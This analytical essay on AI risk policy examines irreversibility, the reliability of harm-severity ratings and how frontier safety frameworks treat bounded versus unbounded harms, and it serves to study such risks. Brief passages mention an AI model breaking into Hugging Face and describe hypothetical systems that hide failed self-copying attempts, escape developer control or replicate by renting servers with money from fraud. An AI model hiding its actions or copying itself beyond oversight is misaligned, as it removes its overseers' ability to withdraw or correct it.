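Defenders can reply that membership in the class depends on what fails to recover. One person's death is a permanent loss to a family, but the society survives and can make the road or the hospital safer. The ruin argument concerns the loss of the whole system, and both of Bostrom's schemes put a single death in a different category from extinction. This answers the objection, but it also makes "irreversible" an incomplete name for the class. A policy has to specify whose recovery it means, as well as which sense of reversibility it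 uses.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide is by definition not an existential risk in Bostrom's scheme, because it destroys one people and not all of humanity. Bostrom does treat genocide as terminal for its victims, and giving high priority to preventing extinction doesn't imply that genocide is tolerable. But a regulator who adopted only the existential-risk class would have no special rule for the permanent destruction of a people. Human-rights assessors would judge its irreversibility from the victims' point of view, and a sensible AI policy would need to do so too.

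### Whether ordinary methods can weigh these losses

If the problem is that some losses are very large, expected value can already include them. A regulator could make the permitted probability fall steeply as the harm grows, as the Dutch did for industrial accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) discusses this kind of limit. For the worst outcomes, the limit would come close to a prohibition, and nobody would have to decide exactly where a separate class begins.

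Expected value can also account for irreversibility. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Publication brings 10 units of benefit if the model is safe and 30 units of harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9, then waiting and publishing only a safe model is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the developer could instead withdraw a dangerous model after only 1 unit of harm, publishing at once would be better than waiting, at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open option value. Here it favors waiting when publication is irreversible, without treating any harm as infinite or putting it in a separate class.

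The calculation requires probabilities, though, and these are unreliable for unprecedented events. Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger. If a safety study estimates the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the study has a serious flaw and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the study's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The average loss may also depend mostly on extreme events that nobody has observed, as in the Pareto example.

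These problems favour a fixed rule over a new calculation for each release. A company under commercial pressure could easily choose assumptions that make a tiny probability look even smaller. It would find it harder to justify an exception to a rule such as "no release without a tested means of shutdown". Expected value can help a legislature decide which rules to adopt, but it is a poor guide for a company judging its own product shortly before launch.

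### Attention to harms occurring now

Another worry is that a special class for future catastrophes will draw staff, money and political attention away from discrimination, fraud and other present harms. Raman and colleagues partly share this concern, and warn that a narrow focus on advanced and "at times futuristic" capabilities could lead to neglect of current hazards and let companies avoid responsibility for slow social damage. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses that depend on a model's capabilities. After consultations, they added other intolerable risks, including large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

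Bostrom's arithmetic makes the worry more serious. If reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, someone who took the figures literally might neglect almost any present harm. Bostrom replies that people rarely act out of concern for humanity as a whole, so when they do, they should spend the effort where it achieves most. That reply works better for a donor choosing between charities than for a government, which has a duty to protect particular people now.

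A separate class of harm does not need a separate budget, and work on it often overlaps with work on other harms. A reliable shutdown procedure and good incident reports help with both ordinary failures and catastrophes. The two kinds of work do compete when the same few evaluators can test a model either for bias or for its ability to help with pathogens, but the evaluators would face the same choice if the risks were unranked.

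### Warnings and withdrawal

A more practical objection is that society may not need special rules because criminals will probably misuse a model on a small scale before anyone does so on a large scale, which would give a warning. If the developer serves the model through an API, so that it runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can block the offenders or withdraw the model within hours. The developer could then prevent the worst harm, even if that harm would be irreversible once it occurred.

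For many kinds of misuse, this is a good argument. Fraudsters make thousands of small attempts, banks and victims report some of them, and the developer can search its records for the accounts responsible. Testing can also provide warnings. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework. But the argument holds only if small incidents come first, someone notices them and connects them to the model, and the developer acts before a large one. Withdrawal also has to remove the dangerous ability, which it can't do once a user has saved the instructions for a weapon.

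Published weights fail the last condition completely, because the developer can't recall the copies. Raman and colleagues add that the developer can't monitor how people use the weights, and that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. A warning would still help hospitals and police prepare, but the developer could no longer respond by withdrawing the model. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest a wider safety margin for models whose weights a developer intends to publish, for example a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

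They also warn against judging each open release only by how much risk it adds to the previous one. If each release is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each one passes the test. A developer can reverse this trend with closed models by withdrawing the latest version, but open releases are permanent.

Even with a closed model, a large harm may also occur without a smaller one first to serve as a warning. A would-be bioterrorist may fail several times in a private laboratory without making anyone ill, so nobody outside learns of the attempts. The first success could start an epidemic, and its size would depend more on how the pathogen spreads than on how much the attacker had practised. Withdrawing the model once investigators had linked it to the disease would not help the people already infected or those they would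 go on to infect.

Some loss-of-control incidents can be reversed, but others might not be. Minor escapes and evasions have already given developers useful warnings, and later models may well provide more. However, developers can withdraw a model only while they still control it. If a system learned to hide its failed attempts to copy itself and then succeeded in copying itself beyond the developer's reach, the first incident anyone noticed could already be irreversible.

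*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argued that models were approaching the risk thresholds that companies had set, so people would have to learn to refuse some releases. A developer that releases a closed model that helps fraudsters can still act after release. But if the weights are published, or the model could help someone start an epidemic, refusing release may be the only chance to prevent the harm.

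## Whether severity and reversibility can be rated reliably

A developer that refuses a release because of the harm it might cause relies on somebody's judgement of how bad that harm would be. Every graded scheme relies on the same kind of judgement and assumes that two competent people will give the same harm much the same grade. Few researchers have tested this assumption. It is easiest to test with incidents that have already happened, because raters can work from the same facts.

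### How the AI Incident Tracker scores past incidents

Members of the public and specialists send reports of harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database. The team behind the MIT AI Risk Repository grades these incidents in its AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents according to *How is AI harming us?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A language model reads the reports and scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), separately for each type of harm.

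The scale began with ten types of harm. Five are mostly material: injury or death, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, other property and the environment. The other five are toxic content, discrimination, violations of people's rights, harm to democracy and loss of privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes the current version, which adds psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.

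In the original tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarised the incident and listed the harms. It then rated their severity in a separate step, using only that list, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the project, has published the wording of the ten-harm scale as it used it in an expert survey. Three of the ten columns show how the levels work:

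| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Mostly or partially reversible |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major and long-term, up to severe damage to an ecosystem |
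| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse, up to irreversible loss of habitat |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Devastation of a continent, up to global ecological collapse |

The levels are very wide. Level 4 for physical harm runs from about a hundred casualties to a million, so two raters can both choose it even if their casualty estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Mylius claims only that the levels rank harms of one type, not that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm.

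Environmental damage is the only column that uses the word "reversible", although the top level for democratic norms includes "authoritarian lock-in", which implies permanence. The environmental column also has almost no data, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Scores for toxic content are more spread out, with fewer negligible ratings each year over seven years.

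### How far two reviewers agreed

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of these ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, using only the incident reports and the same instructions as the model. Each incident needed ten severity scores, which gave 100 pairs of ratings.

The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the reviewers' disagreement with what chance would produce:

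κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two ratings) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the gaps between ratings are squared, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, which is usually interpreted as "fair" agreement. Their disagreement was therefore 69% of what random assignment would have produced. Agreement was higher, at 0.56, when they sorted the same incidents into the EU AI Act's risk levels.

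The low figure may partly reflect how common one score is. Most incidents cause only a few of the ten harms, so most scores are probably 1, and kappa can then be low even when raters usually match. Suppose two raters each find a harm above negligible in 5 of 100 cases, always at level 2, and agree on 2 of those cases. They match 94% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.37. The 94% is not very reassuring, though, because the raters disagree on six of the eight cases in which at least one of them found real harm. The figure also comes from only two reviewers and ten incidents, so another pair could easily have produced a much better or worse one.

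Several of the eight language models in the pilot matched or beat 0.31 on severity without any change to their instructions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that automated classification is a workable way to handle more incidents than people can read. This conclusion is reasonable on cost but less informative about accuracy, because a model can match the human standard here without being very reliable. The comparison also slightly favours the models. The two reviewers were compared with each other before they had talked, while the models were compared with the consensus the reviewers reached afterwards, which presumably contained fewer individual mistakes.

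Repeating the rating does not solve the problem either, because a model can make the same error consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time over repeated runs, averaged across five classification tasks. In earlier spot-checks of the original tool, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from a human's. For financial loss, one point is typically a hundredfold difference.

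### Other incident records

Some of the disagreement between raters comes from gaps in the incident reports, so better raters could not remove it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty about the extent and severity of harm is unavoidable. For example, a journalist may report that a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice without learning what happened to the patient.

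The AI Incident Database's classifications mostly do not grade severity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had two annotators classify each incident independently. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show the results for fields such as the sector, the system's autonomy and the basis of any discrimination. The annotators also assessed a "tangible harm level". An older set of fields records whether anyone died, which was true of 8 incidents in 100. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity and the spread of harm to future versions of its framework. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents.

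*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines three levels of actual harm. An AI incident is any event in which an AI system leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident requires a death or serious harm of one of these kinds. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope" using its own resources.

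That last test depends on the victims as much as on the harm. An outage that overwhelms a small island might be routine for a large country, so two raters would need to agree about local hospitals and emergency budgets to agree on the grade. Capacity to cope also differs from reversibility. A city can cope with a crash that kills ten people, although the deaths are irreversible, and a flood can overwhelm a town that later rebuilds completely. Perset and Aranda accept that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. They also let a series of small events add up to a serious one, unlike the US laws with a single-incident clause.

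| Record or definition | How it grades severity | Where it records reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Tracker | 1 to 5 for each type of harm | In the wording for environmental damage |
| AI Incident Database, CSET fields | A tangible harm level, and whether anyone died | No such field |
| AI Incident Database, MIT fields | Not graded; domain, cause, timing and intent only | No such field |
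| OECD definitions | Incident, serious incident or disaster | For serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

In an annex, Perset and Aranda list reversibility as a separate dimension of harm with two values, reversible and irreversible. They drew it from a review of over 30 standards and laws and left the detailed categories for a later reporting framework.

Neither the Tracker's pilot nor the OECD paper tests whether raters would agree on a yes-or-no field for reversibility, though it looks easier to fill in than a five-point scale. Raters would first have to decide whose recovery they meant. They would also have to wait longer for the information they need than they would when rating severity. Most news reports appear within days of an incident, when a hospital can count the injured but can't say who will recover. Database editors could mark reversibility as unknown at first and check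 again a year later.

### Experts who rate future harms

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

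For every risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With the additional measures, five risks stayed above 10%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

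| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

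Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost identical average severities, but the chance of catastrophe is well above that of false information for dangerous capabilities. Averaging hides this difference because it treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as the same size as the step from level 1 to level 2. A risk that is certain to be "substantial" has an average of 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic.

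The confidence intervals describe the uncertainty in the panel's average, so they are much narrower than the range of individual answers. For weapons and cyberattacks, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 18 to 40 percentage points, depending on how many experts rated that risk. With an average of 21%, some experts must have thought catastrophe very unlikely and others quite likely. Saeri and colleagues report that, in rating severity, experts disagreed most about the catastrophic level, especially for risks with no historical record. They did not apply their test for consensus to the severity ratings.

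This is a different kind of disagreement from the one in the Tracker's pilot. People who grade the same incident report differently disagree about how to use the scale, whereas forecasters can understand the scale identically and still disagree about what will happen. The Delphi results mix both kinds, because "catastrophic" can mean a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Read literally, the first two equate a death with $100,000, while US regulators usually value preventing one at over $10 million. An expert who thought mainly of money would therefore call a harm catastrophic at a much lower severity than one who thought of deaths.

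The grades also depend on where the organisers put the boundaries. In a trial of the survey, a loss of $10 billion was enough for the catastrophic level. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion after finding that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss now belongs to no level.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than most, partly because some volunteered, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used a definition of catastrophe closer to 800 million deaths than to one million. The panel's figures are useful evidence of what specialists fear, but they would be a poor basis for a legal limit on probability.

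### Audits of company frameworks

Companies could reduce the disagreement by specifying how much risk they will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI checked whether companies do this, scoring 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

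One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. None published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. The harm floors of OpenAI and California are not tolerances in this sense because they do not include a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on risk management, also reports that developers lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it.

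The audit relies on judgement too. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. The final percentages don't show how much the raters disagreed at first. The audit gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave them 20% and 5% respectively. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their scoring only written commitments, while AI Lab Watch also considered other conduct.

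Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment exists, which is easier to agree on than whether it is any good. A company could earn full marks for a precise threshold that was far too high. The low scores partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard, but the finding on tolerance doesn't depend much on the exact percentages, because anyone can look for a probability in a framework and see that it is missing. Stelling and colleagues also published the quotations behind each score so that readers can check them.

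### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Even reliable grades can mislead when they are combined, usually in a risk matrix such as the US military's grid of probability and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%.

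First, one cell of the matrix can hold very different hazards. For example, a single cell covers a yearly probability of 1% to 10% and a loss of $100 million to $10 billion (level 4 on the MIT scale). A hazard at the low end of both ranges has an expected loss of $1 million a year (1% of $100 million), while one at the high end of both has an expected loss of $1 billion a year (10% of $10 billion). The matrix gives both the same rating, although the second expected loss is a thousand times larger.

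A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose one splits probability into two bands at 50%, and losses, which range up to $1 billion, into two bands at $500 million. A hazard is High if its probability and loss are both in the upper band, Medium if only one is, and Low if neither is.

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 65% | $100 million | $65 million | Medium |
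| Hazard B | 40% | $350 million | $140 million | Low |

A manager who followed the ratings would deal with A first, although B's expected loss is more than twice as large. For both hazards, the probability in percent and the loss in tens of millions of dollars add up to 75. Among all hazards with that total and a loss below $500 million, every Medium one has a smaller expected loss than every Low one, so choosing at random which to deal with first would work better than following the matrix. Cox found that matrices are most likely to fail in this way when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Many AI risks probably follow that pattern, since minor fraud is common and nobody has recorded an AI-enabled epidemic.

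Matrices remain popular because they are quick to use and don't require numerical estimates that assessors don't have. When assessors do have estimates, plotting them keeps more of the information than a matrix does. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the Delphi results this way, with each of the 24 risks as a point on axes for expected severity and likelihood of significant harm.

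### Models that estimate losses directly

Some researchers try to estimate losses instead of assigning severity grades. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and split each attack into steps. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage, using AI systems' scores on hacking tests as a guide. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to calculate a range of possible losses.

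A model of this kind makes its assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute the number of attackers without rejecting the whole calculation. But multiplying uncertain numbers increases the uncertainty. Suppose a model multiplies four quantities, each of which could be three times too high or too low, and its central estimate is a yearly loss of $900 million. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is a factor of nine either way (3 to the power √4), or from $100 million to $8.1 billion. That covers nearly all of level 4 on the MIT scale, so the model may be no more precise than a grade. If all four errors are in the same direction, the factor can reach 81, and the true loss could be as low as $11 million or as high as $73 billion.

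A developer could know fairly well how much a model increases risk in relative terms while knowing very little about the absolute risk. For example, if AI doubles each attacker's chance of success and changes nothing else, expected losses double however many attackers there are.

For biological weapons, researchers depend even more on opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 skilled forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. The fivefold increase is probably more informative than either percentage, because there are so few past cases to check the starting figure against.

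### Harms that have not happened yet

Incident records can't settle these arguments because they contain little information about rare disasters. Suppose AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe have been in use for four years without one. If the yearly risk is constant, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 53% a year. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant, because the models keep changing, and a year without a catastrophe from a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one.

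Records of harms that have happened are also incomplete. People report incidents voluntarily, so the cases that attract journalists are probably over-represented. The Tracker scores incidents individually, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the Tracker misses harm that builds up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. A thousand incidents at level 1 could together matter more than one at level 3, but they would not change the highest score in the database.

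Near misses help to some extent, because an investigator can learn from one how a safeguard failed. Perset and Aranda count them as hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. But a near miss has no casualties to count. If a guard stops someone at the door with a vial of a dangerous virus, the police learn that the building's security needs work, but they still have to ask an epidemiologist how many people might have died.

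## Whether the schemes separate bounded from unbounded harm

To estimate how many people a stolen virus could have killed, an epidemiologist would first ask whether it spreads from person to person. The amount in the vial limits the harm if the virus doesn't spread this way, but hardly matters if it does. None of the main schemes for classifying AI risks has a class or field for this difference between bounded and unbounded harm. Some put a bounded harm and an unbounded one in different classes, but for other reasons, such as who causes the harm or how new a weapon is.

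### What limits six kinds of harm

| Case | Does the mechanism set a ceiling? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | Yes, for each incident | The thief can take only what the victim can send |
| Chemical attack | Yes | The chemical doesn't reproduce, and it thins out as it drifts |
| Engineered pathogen that passes between people | No, short of everyone who can catch it | Each infected person can infect others |
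| Self-spreading cyberattack | No, short of every machine with the flaw | Each infected machine attacks others |
| Mass manipulation | Uncertain | People may repeat a false story or ignore it |
| Loss of control | Depends on the system | A confined system has fixed resources, but one that copies itself may gain more |

The amount of chemical an attacker has limits how many people it can kill. A container with 1,000 lethal doses can fatally poison at most 1,000 people, even if the attacker delivers every dose perfectly. To double that maximum, the attacker needs twice as much of the chemical.

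A transmissible pathogen has no such limit. In the simplest model of an epidemic, people mix at random, become immune after infection and don't change their behaviour. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the average number of people whom one case infects at the start. If R is 2, z is about 80%. The size of the release doesn't appear in the equation, so ten first cases and a thousand lead to nearly the same total, although an outbreak with only a few first cases is more likely to die out by chance. Real epidemics are usually smaller because people stay at home and governments step in, but those limits come from the response to the disease.

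Mass manipulation could follow either pattern. If each person who believes a false story convinces more than one other on average, the story spreads like a disease. Otherwise the campaign has to reach nearly every new believer itself. Even deceiving one person may cause harm with no clear limit, because a general who believes a forged order could start a war.

### How the schemes classify the six cases

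The next table is an interpretation of the published texts. None of the organisations has sorted these six cases itself. The companies' frameworks rank models instead of harms, so their entries show which threshold a model would reach if it gave the relevant help.

| Scheme | Voice-clone fraud | Chemical attack | Engineered pathogen | Self-spreading cyberattack | Mass manipulation | Loss of control |
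|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Fraud and scams | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Influence at scale | AI pursuing its own goals |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use: criminal content | Malicious use: biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use: biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use: cyberattacks | Malicious use: manipulation | Malfunctions: loss of control |
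| EU Code of Practice | Company decides | CBRN | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Usually not covered | Catastrophic risk, above the floor | Catastrophic risk, above the floor | Catastrophic risk, above the floor and without human oversight | Usually not covered | Catastrophic risk, above the floor |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not covered | High, if the weapon is known | Critical, if new and highly dangerous | High or Critical | Not covered | Partly covered, under self-improvement |
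| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not covered, unless an AI steals by itself | Tier 2, if the weapon is known | Tier 3, if new and highly dangerous | Tier 1, 2 or 3 | Covered, without worked-out tiers | Tier 1, 2 or 3 |
| Anthropic | Not covered | CB-1, if the weapon is known | CB-2, if new | No threshold | No threshold | Partly covered, under AI research and sabotage |
| Google DeepMind | Not covered | CBRN level | CBRN level | Cyber level | Harmful manipulation level | Tentative approach |

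Most of the schemes don't separate bounded from unbounded harm. They usually separate voice-clone fraud from the pathogen, but most group the chemical attack with the pathogen, even though its harm is bounded like the fraud's. The MIT repository puts the self-spreading cyberattack in the same subdomain as the chemical attack and the pathogen, and Meta treats chemical and biological risks as one area. Fraud usually falls outside the US laws because each theft is too small.

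Only OpenAI and Anthropic place the chemical attack and the pathogen at different levels, and they do so because the pathogen in this example is new. If an attacker used smallpox instead, both companies would put the two weapons at the same level.

A few texts come close to recording why a harm has no upper limit. In the EU's Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues include chain reactions among the features that help a company decide whether a risk is systemic, but CBRN and cyber offence risks automatically count as systemic. Companies must also write scenarios for each systemic risk, where they could explain how a pathogen spreads, but the Code doesn't require them to. The EU AI Act mentions chain reactions in Recital 110, which refers to effects on "up to an entire city" or an entire community, though an epidemic could easily spread further.

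OpenAI's category of autonomous replication and adaptation describes a self-sustaining process, but it has no capability threshold because it is a Research Category. The Frontier Governance Framework's examples for its top loss-of-control tier include a similar ability, expanding the model's capacity "against active countermeasures".

That framework's loss-of-control category also includes bounded harms, because OpenAI counts conduct by an autonomous model that would be theft if a human did it. An AI agent that cloned a voice and emptied one bank account on its own initiative could therefore be in the same category as a system that nobody can shut down, though perhaps in a different tier.

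### The chemical and biological pair

Chemical and biological weapons are the clearest test because their mechanisms differ so much. The example in the main table changes two things at once, since its chemical is known and its pathogen is new. Separating novelty from transmissibility gives four cases:

| Weapon | Passes between people? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known nerve agent | No | High | CB-1 |
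| Known pathogen, such as smallpox | Yes | High | CB-1 |
| New nerve agent | No | Possibly Critical | Possibly CB-2 |
| New pathogen that passes between people | Yes | Critical, if highly dangerous | CB-2 |

The rating changes with novelty in both companies' columns. For known weapons, transmissibility alone doesn't change the rating, even though it already makes a large difference to the possible harm.

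Suppose a model helps one novice make 1,000 lethal doses of a known nerve agent and helps another make a known pathogen with an R of 2. The nerve agent can kill at most 1,000 people. In a city of a million where nobody responds to the outbreak, the pathogen infects about 800,000. If it kills 1% of them, 8,000 people die. Travellers also carry it to other cities. A second nerve-agent attack of the same size would double the maximum number of deaths, while a second release of the pathogen in the first city would barely change the total.

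OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, but it mentions "ease of transmission" only in its description of the Critical level. That description also makes an imprecise comparison with the top class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which includes anthrax and botulism, diseases that don't normally spread from person to person.

The tiers can even put the bounded weapon higher. A model that could run the equipment to make anthrax without human help would be Critical, while one that guides a novice through making smallpox would be only High, although smallpox could cause a far larger disaster. The tier also affects OpenAI's response, since OpenAI lists contributing to pandemic preparedness among its measures at Critical but not at High.

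Anthropic's division by novelty is better justified than it may seem. People usually have less immunity to a new pathogen, and doctors may have no vaccine or treatment for it, so it can infect more people and kill a larger share of them. The February 2026 wording of CB-2 includes a comparison to COVID-19, which would probably exclude a new nerve agent. This brings the threshold closer to separating bounded from unbounded harm, but known transmissible pathogens remain in CB-1 with known chemicals.

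There are also practical reasons to keep chemical and biological weapons in one category. A developer can train a model to refuse both kinds of request, screen conversations for both, and use the same security to protect the weights from theft. But a gap that lets through help with smallpox is far more dangerous than one that lets through help with a nerve agent, which matters when a developer has to choose which gap to close first.

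### Contained and self-spreading cyberattacks

Cyber tiers mostly measure a model's skill at breaking into well-defended systems. Suppose an attacker uses a model to enter one hospital's network and encrypt its files. To attack another hospital, the attacker or the model has to break in again. Now suppose the model writes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Once the attacker releases it, every infected machine searches for others to infect.

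OpenAI describes the danger from a model rated High as an increase in "the volume of existing cyberattacks". A thousand separate break-ins and one worm that infects a thousand machines could both come from such a model, and both would increase the volume. But only the worm can spread to another thousand machines without more work by the attacker.

The Critical level covers both kinds of attack too. A model might find a new flaw in a military system and exploit it once, or build a worm that exploits it. But even an unsophisticated worm can spread through an old flaw if millions of owners haven't installed the fix. In OpenAI's other framework, help with such a worm might fit Tier 1, which includes technical help with known methods of attack. A skilled but contained attack can therefore require a higher tier than a crude attack that spreads by itself.

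In the EU's Code, Samwald and colleagues define cyber offence as "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". A company could argue that a crude worm falls outside this definition because it is large-scale but not sophisticated.

To judge the harm from a worm, an assessor needs to know how far it can spread, what it does on each machine, and whether the owners can restore their files. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses Stuxnet as a precedent for cyber risk. This worm reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It also reached computers elsewhere but did little to most of them, because it was designed to sabotage particular industrial equipment. A different program that spread in the same way could have erased every disk it reached. Even if nothing limits a worm's spread, the damage may be mostly reversible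 if good backups exist.

### Whether the schemes were built for other purposes

The schemes blur the line between bounded and unbounded harm, perhaps because they were designed for other purposes, such as helping people search a catalogue, setting legal duties or deciding when a model needs stricter safeguards.

This explains the laws fairly well, because a prosecutor trying to establish whether a developer broke its published framework gains little from knowing whether a harm was bounded. It also explains the repository, although a separate field would help a ministry that wanted to list every risk of runaway spread.

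It explains the companies' frameworks less well, because boundedness affects which safeguards work. One safeguard in the Preparedness Framework is usage monitoring. OpenAI says a developer might argue that monitors can catch malicious users "before they have achieved an unacceptable scale of harm". Suppose the monitors take a week to identify a dangerous user. A fraudster who cheats 20 people a day will have cheated 140, and a ban then prevents further thefts. But if the user released a pathogen on the first day, a ban on the seventh won't stop the outbreak. The monitors would have to identify the user before the release, so a time limit that suits fraud would be much too long for a pathogen.

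OpenAI may distinguish bounded from unbounded harm in its internal work. Its Safeguards Reports list the ways a severe harm could happen and match each one with safeguards, so reviewers could set a shorter limit for pathogens than for chemicals. But the published tiers don't require this, and outsiders can't check whether reviewers do it.

### How uncertain the boundary is

The schemes may also leave out the distinction because the boundary is hard to draw. A small error in estimating R can put a pathogen on the wrong side of it. If R is 0.9, one introduced case leads to ten cases on average, including the first. If R is 1.1 and the outbreak takes hold, the simple model predicts that about 18% of the population will catch the disease, or about 180,000 people in a city of a million. Before anyone has caught a new pathogen, experts may struggle to say whether its R is above or below 1.

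A bounded harm can also become unbounded as technology changes. Suppose an AI agent steals $1,500 a month through voice-clone fraud and costs $500 a month to run. If it can rent servers and start copies of itself, it can pay for itself and two copies the next month. If each copy does the same, one agent could become 729 after six months (3⁶). Each victim can still lose only the money they have, but the number of thefts no longer depends on how many criminals take part. Growth stops when the agents run out of victims or servers, or when banks and police intervene.

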